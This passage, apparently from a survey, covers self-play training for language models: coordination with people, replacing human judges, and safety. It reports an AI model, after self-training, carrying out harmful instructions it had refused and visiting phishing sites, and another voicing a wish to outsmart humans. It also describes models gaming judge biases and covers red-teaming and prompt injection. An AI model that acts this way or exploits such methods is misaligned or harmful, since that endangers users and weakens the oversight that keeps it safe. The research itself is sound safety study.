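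An adversary can also look for partners that the learner handles badly. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) adapts the idea of regret from PAIRED, the maze-building method, and rewards the adversary with

regret = partner's score with a copy of itself − partner's score with the learner

If a partner scores 100 with a copy of itself and 40 with the learner, the regret is the difference, 60. A partner that always sabotages the game would be useless to the adversary, because it scores nothing even with a copy of itself.

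Most of these methods have been compared in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points for each dish they deliver. Jha and colleagues kept a single self-play partner but varied the kitchen, using a generator that can produce about 10^17 layouts. They had 80 people play in two kitchens that the agent had never seen. People scored higher with this agent than with one trained by Fictitious Co-Play, even though that one had trained in the kitchen used for the test.

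Teams with the agent trained in varied kitchens scored lower than teams with an agent trained in the test kitchen using E3T, another self-play method. But people rated the agent from varied kitchens as more adaptable and less frustrating, and it bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that getting out of people's way may have lowered its teams' scores. The better partner therefore depends partly on whether people care more about the score or about how it feels to play.

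Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partners and the kitchens. They trained a group of partners across many kitchens, then trained a final agent with those partners. The final agent also had to predict what would happen next, which required anticipating its partner's moves. In tests with 73 people, again in unfamiliar kitchens, it scored significantly higher than agents trained by every other method, including training on varied kitchens alone. People also found it the most adaptable.

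These results from tests with real people are encouraging for training without human data. But the rival methods in both studies were also trained without human play, so the studies do not show whether human data would have helped further. They also do not show how an agent compares with a human as a partner. In another Overcooked study, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played with several kinds of agent, and these human-agent teams generally scored lower than teams of two agents.

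Overcooked may also be too easy a test. *OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that agents fail with strangers in Overcooked mostly because a stranger leads them into situations they never saw in training. Practice in varied kitchens would fix that, but it would not teach an agent which of two equally good signals a person has in mind, the difficulty in the lever game and in Hanabi.

### Can written conventions replace human games?

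Hanabi players on the website hanab.live share a written set of conventions for interpreting hints. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) used more than 100,000 of these players' two-player games to train programs to stand in for them, then tested other programs by having them play with these stand-ins.

Without human data, plain self-play scored 10.16 and Off-Belief Learning scored 21.04. Off-Belief Learning trains an agent to interpret each move as if a simple, fixed strategy had produced it, which keeps agents from developing private codes. A program that trained with an imitation of human players scored 19.41 when the imitation was learned from 1,858 human games, and 22.59 when it was learned from the full collection. Off-Belief Learning therefore did better than training with a small set of human games, but a very large set gave the best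 result.

Off-Belief Learning did much worse in a later test. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, paired it with the same stand-ins and with Will-Hanabi, a program that follows the basic written conventions exactly. They also tested language models that wrote a Hanabi-playing program and spent up to two hours improving it, using only the results of games the program played with itself. Some of the models received a description of the conventions.

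| Program | Human input beyond the rules | With the stand-ins | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | None | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Off-Belief Learning | None | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | Pretraining | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | Pretraining and written conventions | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Self-play guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | Pretraining and written conventions | 21.75 | 21.97 |

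For the last row, the researchers trained a network by self-play but penalised it for departing from the moves of GPT-6 Astra's program. This network was the strongest partner for both, and it needed no recordings of human games. But people had still supplied the conventions and the text from which the language model learned to read them.

Pretraining can help even without a description of the conventions, perhaps because models that learned from similar text make similar assumptions, but this does not always work. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave older models a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and can switch on a light to tell Bob which. They earn 10 if Bob guesses correctly and lose 10 if he doesn't. Alice can also pay 5 to let Bob see the animal. Without a shared code, using the light earns nothing on average, while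 paying earns them 5. But Gemini 3 Pro decided that switching on the light naturally meant "cat", while GPT-5.2 decided that it meant "dog".

Chirra and colleagues got much better results by telling newer models to write programs that would work with strangers. In one OvercookedV2 kitchen, agents from ordinary self-play scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with separately trained ones, while GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 138 and 137 respectively. When the models were instead told to write programs that scored as high as possible with copies of themselves, the more capable models' programs scored higher with copies but lost more of their score with strangers. Greater ability does not make self-play more compatible with other players unless compatibility is part of the training goal.

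All the partners in these tests of language models were programs. Human players differ in skill and may change or forget conventions during a game. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) paired people with Hanabi agents that had learned from human games. The agents played better than human experts with a wide range of strangers, but human experts did clearly better when the partner was also an expert.

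## Can self-play replace human judgement where answers cannot be checked?

In Hanabi, the final score shows how well two players worked together. A story, advice or a letter of condolence has no such score, so training needs another way to decide which of two answers is better. Some methods that researchers call self-play still rely on people to make that decision, while others use a language model.

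### Competing against human answers

In SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning, a language model competes with its own previous version, and human answers serve as the target. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning. In each round, the old version answers prompts from the fine-tuning data, and a new version learns to tell those answers from the human ones. The new version then becomes the next opponent. Training minimises the average of

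loss = log(1 + e^(−d))

d = λ log [P_new(human answer) / P_old(human answer)] − λ log [P_new(old model's answer) / P_old(old model's answer)]

where λ controls how far the model moves in a round. The number d is positive when the new version has raised the probability of the human answer by a larger factor than that of the old model's answer.

Training stops once the model matches the human data. At that point both answers in a pair come from the same distribution, so d averages zero whatever the new version does. Because the loss curve bends upwards, the average loss is lowest when d is zero for every pair, at log 2 or about 0.69. The new version reaches that minimum by staying identical to the old one. Chen and colleagues also prove that if the old version differs from the human data, some value of λ leaves room to improve.

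Suppose that, for an empty list, 80 per cent of programmers would make the averaging function raise an error and 20 per cent would make it return zero, while the model does each half the time. If λ is 2 and every round reaches the lowest possible loss, the model will choose the error 67 per cent of the time after one round, 74 per cent after two and 77 per cent after three. This share approaches 80 per cent but never exceeds it, even if raising an error is always the better choice.

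SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2 using 50,000 prompts. The gain was 2.7 points in the first round, 1.3 in the second and almost nothing by the fourth. Chen and colleagues compared SPIN with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a reward model. DPO uses the same formula as SPIN, except that a person or another model has chosen the better answer in each pair. After one round, SPIN matched a model trained with DPO on 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4, and after two rounds it overtook that model.

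SPIN therefore does without human feedback but still needs demonstrations, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed human target limits how good the model can become. In practice, their target answers came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues produced by OpenAI's models rather than by people.

### A game scored by people's preferences

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, keep people's judgements and change how training uses them. Ordinary RLHF turns those judgements into one score per answer. Nash learning instead fits a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. The goal is then the strategy

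π* = the π that maximises [min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)]

This is a game between two language models in which one player's win is the other's loss, so the minimax theorem applies. At the equilibrium, the model's answers win at least half of comparisons against any rival's, as scored by the preference model.

The method matters most when preferences are circular. Munos and colleagues give an example with three groups of people, each of which cares about only one comparison. This example fits the averaging function well.

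| Share of people | What they prefer for an empty list |
|---|---|
| 30% | An error rather than zero |
| 35% | Zero rather than nothing |
| 35% | Nothing rather than an error |

If the indifferent people choose at random, the error beats returning zero in 65 per cent of comparisons (30 plus half of 70), returning zero beats returning nothing in 67.5 per cent, and returning nothing beats the error in 67.5 per cent. No set of scores can represent this cycle, because each option would need a higher score than the one it beats. A reward model fitted to these choices scores returning zero slightly higher than the other two, so a language model trained to maximise the score will always return zero, although the error beats it in 65 per cent of comparisons.

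The equilibrium is to return zero 35 per cent of the time, raise an error 35 per cent and return nothing 30 per cent. It also responds more smoothly to changes in the population. If the first group grew to 36 per cent and the others shrank to 32 per cent each, the model trained on scores would switch from always returning zero to always raising an error, while the equilibrium would move to 32, 32 and 36 per cent.

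To find the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues train the model against a blend of its current and starting versions. They prove that the newest version converges in a simplified setting, so their method, unlike fictitious play, doesn't require storing old versions. Developers can also penalise both players for drifting from the starting model, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the game then has exactly one equilibrium. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same game to diffusion models, which generate images.

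In Nash learning, the model plays against a copy of itself, but the payoffs still come from people. Munos and colleagues suggest that a language model could supply the first version of the preference model, which human choices would then refine. The equilibrium also doesn't give each person what they want. Someone who needs an error gets one about a third of the time, and finding out what that person needs would be more useful.

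### The model as its own judge

Yuan and colleagues (2024) introduced self-rewarding language models, which replace human judges with the model itself. The model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them, and trains with DPO to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model risks reinforcing its own biases. This resembles the false agreement that ruined some of the Absolute Zero runs, except that no program can reveal the mistake.

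*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* supplements a separate reward model with self-scoring. One model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, writes instructions as the challenger and follows them as the solver. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scores the answers. The solver earns that score, and the challenger earns the negative of the solver's average score. With an earlier reward model, the solver had learned to answer most requests in Python, even when nobody had asked for code. The researchers therefore had the starting model also grade each exchange out of 7, with points for a clear request, a useful answer and a style the user would probably like. Both roles receive this grade, so the challenger no longer gains by making the exchange worthless.

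The researchers tested the trained models on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the starting model's. Ties count separately, so the starting model would win only a third of comparisons with itself. The model trained by self-play won 40.6 per cent, and the one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on a public set of instructions won 40.9 per cent. Further training by self-play raised the second model's win rate to 43.1 per cent. It did much better on one group of conversational requests, but worse on a group that resembled what chatbot users ask.

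This is a good result for self-made tasks, but it is weak evidence on whether self-play can replace human judgement, because both methods used the same reward model. Skywork's developers built that model from preference data that people and AI systems had curated together. The researchers expect the reward model's quality to limit what self-play can achieve.

### Rubrics written from documents

A model might judge its own work better if it had information that the solver lacked. SPICE used documents in this way for questions with a definite answer. Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, extend the idea to health advice, creative writing and general requests. Their system, POP, uses one model throughout:

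1. The model reads a document, such as a medical article or a book summary, and writes a request and a reference answer based on it.
2. Without the document, it writes up to 32 answers to the request.
3. With the document again, it writes a rubric of up to five criteria, each with a weight.
4. It grades every answer on each criterion as 0, 1 or 2, and the weighted average is the answer's score.

A health rubric might give a weight of 4 to naming the right treatment and 1 to clear writing. An answer that earns 2 for the treatment and 1 for the writing then scores (4 × 2 + 1 × 1) / 5 = 1.8. DPO trains the model to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest. The system discards pairs whose lengths differ by more than 100 words, to stop the model from learning that longer answers are better.

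| Test | Standard in the test | Qwen-2.5-7B, before and after | Instruction-tuned version, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, 500 requests | Medical experts' rubrics | 26.7 → 29.6 | 40.4 → 41.1 |
| Creative Writing V3 | The benchmark's rubrics | 42.3 → 44.3 | 59.8 → 62.6 |
| IFEval | Programs that check instructions such as a word limit | 31.8 → 36.7 | 70.3 → 72.3 |
| Arena-Hard | Comparison with GPT-4's answers | 12.3 → 16.2 | 50.1 → 53.8 |

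GPT-4.1-mini graded every test except IFEval. The gains are modest but consistent, although the base model's 2-point gain in creative writing is not much larger than the measurement error. POP also beat further pretraining on the same documents in every test. Fine-tuning on the reference answers did slightly better than POP in one case, the base model on IFEval.

Huang and colleagues also checked the grades by having a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write its own rubrics and rank the same health answers. Its rankings had a correlation of only 0.34 with the original ones. But POP trains only on the best and worst answers, and the stronger model ranked these in the same order, or tied them, 85 per cent of the time. When the model wrote its rubrics without the document, this fell to 82 per cent, so most of the agreement came from the model's existing knowledge.

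In a second check, medical experts wrote the requests and rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers against those rubrics. POP's agreement with these scores on the best and worst answers was 79 per cent, even though it had no documents to consult. So a 7-billion-parameter model can often tell a good health answer from a bad one by the experts' standard. But its scores tend to be too high. Given identical rubrics, it scored an answer higher than GPT-4o-mini did 56 per cent of the time and lower 23 per cent.

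In POP, the documents supply some of the facts, the researchers' prompts describe what a rubric should contain, and the model's judgement of quality comes from its earlier training. The experiments cover a single round of training, which is too short to show whether the grading would stay reliable as the model learned to get high scores from its own grader.

### Can a hint take the place of a judge?

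Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, train without any judge. Their challenger writes a request and a short hint for answering it. The solver answers twice, once without the hint and once with it, and trains with DPO to prefer the hinted answer. The challenger's reward depends on how much the hint changes the solver's view of its original answer:

δ = average over the answer's tokens of [log P(token | request) − log P(token | request and hint)]

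If every token of the original answer had a probability of 0.5 without the hint and 0.4 with it, δ would be log(0.5 / 0.4), or about 0.22. In training it was typically around 0.05. A high δ should mean that the request is hard and the hint adds something the solver did not think of. The system subtracts penalties for long hints and repeated requests, so the challenger cannot raise its reward just by writing more.

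However, δ measures change, which need not be improvement. A hint to answer in a pirate's voice would make the original answer much less likely, and so would a hint containing a false fact. The challenger is prompted to give hints that lead to noticeably better answers, but the reward does not measure whether they do. Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of G-Zero approaches the best possible model, with an error that grows with the share of pairs in which the hinted answer is worse. The proof does not establish how often hints help.

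Partly for this reason, the solver trains only on the half of the pairs with the lowest δ. Large changes can make training unstable and can also mean that the hint gave away the answer.

After two rounds, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 24.1 to 27.9 per cent on AlpacaEval, where another language model compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 8.9 to 8.5 per cent. Qwen's clearest gain was in competition mathematics, from 7.2 to 12.4 per cent on one test, although mathematics made up less than a tenth of its training pairs. That gain isn't evidence of better writing or advice.

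Chu and colleagues later ran G-Zero as a baseline for J-Zero and got different results. The same Qwen model's AlpacaEval score rose from 12.9 to 18.4 per cent. They used a different judge model and their own training runs, so it is hard to tell which results better reflect what people would think of the answers.

### Training the judge as well

A fixed judge can stop being useful once it can no longer tell the solver's answers apart. J-Zero tries to avoid this by training the judge alongside the challenger and the solver. To train the judge without new human choices, Chu and colleagues build pairs of answers in which they expect one to be better because of how the system produced it.

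In half of the pairs, the solver's answer counts as better than the challenger's answer to the same request, because only the solver has trained to answer well. In the other half, the challenger splits the request into three to five smaller tasks, the solver does each one, and the challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the solver's single-attempt answer.

To check these assumptions, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers. It chose the solver's answer over the challenger's in 88 per cent of pairs at first and in about 66 per cent later. It chose the combined answer in 21 per cent of pairs in the first round, so most of those labels were wrong. From the fourth round it chose the combined answer more than half the time, and eventually in 70 to 80 per cent of pairs.

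The system improved through all ten rounds despite the poor early labels. The table gives the average score for Qwen3-4B-Base on three open-ended benchmarks, as scored by other language models.

| Training | Judge during training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | None | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | Agreement among the solver's answers | 12.7 |
| J-Zero, judge frozen | Skywork reward model, 8 billion parameters | 16.4 |
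| J-Zero | The same model, trained further | 20.8 |
| J-Zero, judge frozen | Skywork reward model, 3 billion parameters | 19.6 |
| J-Zero | The same model, trained further | 22.3 |

J-Zero's subtitle includes the words "from Zero Data", but its judge starts as an off-the-shelf reward model from the same Skywork family that *Language Self-Play* used. With the larger judge, training against a frozen copy produced about three-fifths of the full improvement over the base model. G-Zero and R-Zero had no reward model, so their lower scores do not show that training the judge made the difference. Comparing frozen and trained judges is fairer, and training the judge added 4.4 points for the larger one and 2.7 for the smaller. Choosing the smaller judge over the larger one helped about as much, adding 3.2 points when both were frozen. The benefit may also depend on the model being trained, since Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct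 gained only 0.35 points.

The labels are also less independent of the judge than they seem, because the solver learns to write whatever the judge scores highly. If the judge favours long answers, the solver will write them, and the new pairs will train the judge to prefer longer answers. This does not seem to have happened here, but the researchers needed outside labels to find that out. On a separate benchmark for reward models, the judge's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent on pairs in which the better answer had the plainer style.

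### How style misleads model judges

Most of these experiments use a language model to judge the final answers as well, so a bias shared by the training judge and the test judge could pass for progress. Yu and colleagues, who surveyed research on self-play for language models, measured three such biases. They annotated 150 pairs of answers in which length, formatting or a confident, professional tone might tempt a judge to prefer the worse answer. Nine models then chose between the answers, first without a rubric and then with one. These are their average accuracies:

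| Possible distraction | Without a rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 48% | 75% |
| Formatting | 42% | 70% |
| Tone | 51% | 78% |

Guessing would pick the better answer in 50 per cent of pairs. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-Mini picked it in only 24 per cent of the length pairs, so it was following length rather than quality. Averaged over the three biases, individual judges scored between 36 and 54 per cent without rubrics and between 64 and 84 per cent with them. Two models built as reward models were among the weakest with a rubric, at 65 per cent each.

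There were only 50 pairs for each bias, so small differences between judges mean little. The pairs were also chosen to be difficult, so model judges may do better than chance on ordinary answers. But self-play makes hard cases more common, because a solver that trains against a judge for thousands of steps will find the answers the judge overrates, much as the adversaries in Go searched for positions KataGo misjudged.

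Rubrics help because they give the judge something to look for besides polish. But a rubric sets the standard for a good answer, so people who write one are still supplying human judgement. If the model writes it, as in POP, the rubric may omit the same things the model overlooks in an answer.

### Why practice cannot reveal what people want

Better judges would make self-play more reliable, but they could not remove the need for information about people. Imagine two companies that use the same code. One needs the averaging function to return zero for an empty list, because a missing value would break its reports. The other needs an error, because a false zero would corrupt its accounts. A developer trains a model by self-play, and the result depends on

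trained model = F(starting model, rules, prompts, settings, random numbers)

If none of these inputs indicates which company the model is for, both companies will get the same model. Suppose it returns zero with probability p. It suits the first company with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so the average across the two is one half, whatever p is. More training may make the model more consistent or improve its code, but it cannot raise that average.

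If some people wanted to play a version of Go in which the smaller territory wins, the board and the legal moves would stay the same. A program could master either version by self-play, but only after somebody told it which one to play. AlphaGo Zero did not need human judgements because its rules already specified that the larger territory wins. A system can learn physical facts by taking measurements, but to learn what the people in a company want, it has to observe them, ask them or read what they have written, all of which are human input.

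### How much does a base model already know?

An obvious reply is that a language model already contains a great deal of information about people's preferences before self-play begins, because its pretraining text is full of reviews, complaints, edits and arguments about what makes good code or good prose. POP's 79 per cent agreement under the experts' rubrics supports this reply. Self-play may then only have to turn that knowledge into behaviour, as it does with latent knowledge of mathematics.

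This makes it plausible that developers will need far fewer new human judgements. If the model already understands both companies' reasons, one sentence in the request can tell it which behaviour to choose. People would then state their preferences when they use the model, and less often during training. A developer could fairly call this training without new human labels, though the preferences would still come from people.

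Pretraining cannot settle whose preferences should count when people disagree. Even InstructGPT's contractors, who worked from shared instructions, often disagreed. Suppose the pretraining text suggests that 70 per cent of programmers prefer to raise an error. If self-play rewards the more popular choice, the model may end up raising an error every time, leaving the other 30 per cent worse off than before training. Somebody still has to decide whether to follow the majority, mix the answers as in Nash learning, or ask each user.

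The text also goes out of date as people's expectations change, partly in response to AI systems. A phrase that once seemed polished can become tiresome after chatbots have used it widely, but a closed loop would keep rewarding it. The model may also have learned some preferences incorrectly, and self-play cannot correct a mistake that all its roles share.

A small amount of fresh human data might largely correct this. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* describes R-Few, a version of R-Zero that shows the challenger up to five human examples at a time and also trains the solver on such examples. With Qwen3-8B-Base, Yu and colleagues raised R-Zero's average on nine reasoning benchmarks from 53.7 to 55.1 using 1 per cent of a collection of 232,000 examples, and to 56.7 using 5 per cent. A model trained on the whole collection scored 56.0. With a smaller model, training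 on the whole collection was clearly better, scoring 54.3 against R-Few's 50.7. However, answers on these benchmarks can be marked right or wrong, and nobody has yet shown that a few thousand human judgements would stabilise self-play as well in writing or advice.

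## What happens to safety when people judge less?

Developers usually want a language model to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack, and to answer others that only look similar. Training a model to do this has relied on testers called red-teamers, who write requests designed to get past its safeguards, and on other people who judge its replies. Self-play can do much of the red-teamers' work, but judging is harder to automate because people decide what counts as harm.

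### Training a model against its own attacks

A fixed set of harmful requests soon stops being useful for safety training, because the model learns to handle those requests while real attackers try something else. Liu, Jiang and colleagues therefore had one model play both attacker and defender in a system they call Self-RedTeam (*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, 2025).

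The attacker rewrites a request it is given. If the request is harmful, such as one for a program that deletes government files, the attacker tries to disguise its purpose. If the request is harmless, such as one for a program that reads public government files, the attacker tries to make it look suspicious. The defender replies, and a classifier labels the exchange. The defender earns one reward for a harmless reply and another for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one. If each reward is worth one point, the main outcomes are as follows.

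| Request | Reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer that is not a refusal | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | 2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 |

The attacker receives the opposite reward, plus a bonus for keeping the purpose of the original request. The harmless requests matter because a defender that saw only harmful ones could win by refusing everything.

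Liu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised zero-sum version of this game, the defender is safe against every request once the two sides reach an equilibrium. Suppose a refusal always scores 0 and a harmful reply scores less than 0. The defender can always refuse, so the value of the game is at least 0. At equilibrium the attacker already chooses the requests that are worst for the defender, so no other request can give the defender a score below that value. Every reply therefore scores at least 0, so none is harmful.

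The guarantee covers only what the classifier labels harmful, and a model that refused everything would also satisfy it. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

The experiments used 26,000 existing requests, half harmful and half harmless. The table compares self-play with training the same 14-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of attacks. The first three rows show how often attacks succeeded.

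| Test | Before training | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, disguised harmful requests | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| HarmBench, disguised harmful requests | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN, known attacks | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Self-play had a clear advantage on WildJailbreak but none on DAN. It also kept the attacks varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86 per cent of its attacks, whereas under self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent.

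Both trained models in the table were also trained on the original model's answers to ordinary requests, to preserve their conversational ability. Without this training, self-play reduced successful attacks on WildJailbreak further, to 27.2 per cent, but the model's win rate on AlpacaEval's everyday requests fell from 36.9 to 21.0 per cent. With it, the win rate was 38.1 per cent.

The defence was much weaker against an attacker that planned over several turns of conversation. Such attacks still succeeded 62 to 80 per cent of the time against the three trained models Liu and colleagues tested this way. In Self-RedTeam, the defender had trained on single requests, so it had little practice at noticing a harmful purpose that emerged gradually.

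### Who decides what counts as harm?

Self-RedTeam uses a classifier called WildGuard. To build it, Rao, Han and colleagues (*WildGuard*, 2024) chose 13 categories of risk, including misinformation and breaches of privacy, and collected about 87,000 training examples. Language models wrote many of these, but others came from real conversations and from collections written by human annotators. GPT-4 checked the labels on much of the machine-written material.

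To audit GPT-4's labels, people annotated 500 examples. GPT-4 matched the majority of annotators 92 per cent of the time on whether a request was harmful, 95 per cent on whether a reply was a refusal, and only 82 per cent on whether a reply was harmful. The annotators also disagreed most about harmful replies. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement among three annotators was 0.50 on that question and 0.72 on refusals.

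Nobody has to judge individual replies during self-play, but the standard used to score the attacker and defender came from these earlier judgements. People agree least about the part of that standard that matters most for safety. If WildGuard misses some kind of harm, the attacker gets no reward for finding it and the defender never learns to avoid it.

To check whether their model had merely learned WildGuard's quirks, Liu and colleagues trained another copy with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard. That copy scored better than the first on 8 of 11 measures. They also found improvements on tests that used other judges. The gains are therefore probably real, though several classifiers could still miss the same problems.

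Written rules can replace the classifier. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), a language model grades each reply from 1 to 5 under an explicit list of prohibited uses. An explicit list makes the standard easier to inspect and change, but someone still has to write it.

### Does the attacker need to learn?

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) object to using one model as both attacker and defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is already unsafe in one sense. Their system, AdvGame, trains a separate model for each role. They also reject the zero-sum reward, because an attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish. AdvGame's attacker instead has to make the defender treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful.

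In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, AdvGame cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 69.6 to 8.5 per cent, compared with 41.1 per cent for Self-RedTeam. The results were weaker with a Llama model. AdvGame still performed well on WildJailbreak, but it reduced the success rate of DAN attacks only from 49.3 to 42.0 per cent. The trained Llama model also answered just 69.9 per cent of harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 98.8 per cent.

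Paulus and colleagues also changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. These are the attack success rates for the Qwen model.

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the required format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each reply separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |

Training the attacker helped, but the defender achieved about 87 per cent of its improvement on WildJailbreak against an untrained attacker. Having the judge compare two replies instead of scoring each one separately made a bigger difference. Paulus and colleagues think separate scores are easier for the models to exploit. As in software repair, much of the benefit of self-play seems to come from plentiful practice with reliable marking.

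A learning attacker can also become repetitive. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attackers and defenders with GRPO, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. A 14-billion-parameter attacker produced a more robust defender than a 7-billion-parameter one, but the attackers settled on a narrow set of approaches. Two techniques for varying their wording did not fix this, because an attacker can change its words without changing its strategy. The researchers suspect this narrow range of strategies is why the defender struggled with unfamiliar attacks.

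They also found that the defender dominates if both roles start untrained, because refusing a weak attack is easier than inventing a strong one. They therefore trained the attacker alone first. *MAGIC* (2026) also prepares its attacker first, then freezes each model in turn while the other learns. *CHASE* (2026) addresses attackers that earn rewards after drifting from the harmful purpose. It multiplies a score for getting past the safeguards by a score for keeping the purpose, so an attack that fails at either earns nothing.

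### Attacker training at OpenAI

OpenAI has applied the idea on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained with about as much computing as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. The attacker mainly practises prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The defender should ignore those instructions and finish the user's task.

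This standard requires fewer difficult judgements than harmfulness does. People decide in advance whose instructions take priority, and a program can often check whether the defender followed the wrong ones. People also limit what the attacker may alter, since the defender would learn little from an attacker with unrealistic powers. For requests about dangerous subjects, where no simple check exists, the system still relies on rubrics.

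In a controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could try its attacks on the defender and revise them, and a model that learned through self-play. The self-play attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often came to rely on a narrow class of attacks, so the full system used many different defenders, much as AlphaStar's league used many opponents.

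GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human red-teamers had in scenarios from a 2025 competition. Wallace and colleagues then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a new exercise based on the same competition, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4 per cent of its attempts against GPT-5.6, which also resisted all the recorded human attacks.

These results are strong, but GPT-5.6 had trained against the same attacker that tested it, and recorded human attacks cannot adapt to a new defender. KataGo also learned to resist known attacks, but new adversaries then beat it. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red has not, so red-teamers remain useful even if they write far fewer training examples.

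### When safety is not part of the reward

All of these systems reward safe behaviour. Most self-play for mathematics and code rewards only correct answers, and it might change a model's behaviour in unintended ways.

In the Absolute Zero paper, Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters occasionally produced worrying reasoning while training on its own tasks. In an example they call an "uh-oh moment", the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call for research on safer training.

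The transcript justifies investigation but is weak evidence that self-play creates hostile goals. It does not show how often such reasoning occurred, whether the model would have written something similar before training, or whether the words affected its actions. The model had also learned from human text, which contains many stories about machines outwitting people. Yu and colleagues suggest that self-play could amplify such reasoning, but they do not measure whether it does.

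In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured safety before and after self-training. They gave harmful requests to four Absolute Zero models, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, and to the Qwen models they were trained from. All four became less safe after self-training. When the researchers repeated the training on the two smaller models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually. The self-made tasks did not need to contain anything harmful for safety to decline.

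The starting models were general and coding base models, so self-play was not necessarily undoing careful safety training. But Shao and colleagues saw a similar decline in two systems that began with more training in how to respond to people. One was a 70-billion-parameter model that had practised planning in environments it generated. The other operated a computer and chose its own exercises. After self-training, the second system carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites.

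These comparisons show a change, but not that self-made tasks are worse for safety than human-made ones. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that models can also lose their safeguards after ordinary training on harmless reasoning problems. Any training that rewards only correct answers may make a model less likely to refuse.

In the same paper, including just 50 examples of safe reasoning in the training kept attack success low without reducing the model's reasoning ability. Shao and colleagues instead tried to repair an Absolute Zero model after self-play, but extra safety training raised its share of safe answers from 59.5 to only 62.75 per cent, still below its original level. The two studies used different models and data, but it may be easier to preserve safety during self-play than to restore it later. A developer would at least need to test for safety throughout the run, because rising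 scores in mathematics and code would not reveal a decline in safety.

### Debate: stretching a person's judgement

Attacker-defender training works best when a judge can recognise a bad answer. As systems become more capable, people may have to judge answers they cannot check themselves, such as a long security review. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a form of self-play for this problem in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018).

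In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers in front of a human judge, who picks a winner. One copy's win is the other's loss, so training resembles self-play in Go, except that a person decides who wins instead of the rules of the game. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. If so, honest argument would be the winning strategy, and the judge would only have to follow the debate rather than solve the problem.

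Suppose a judge must decide the total of a million numbers but has time to check only one of them. The first debater gives a total, and the second says it is wrong. The first must then give a subtotal for each half of the list. If the total is false, at least one subtotal must be false too, and the second debater points to it. They repeat the process on that half, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up.

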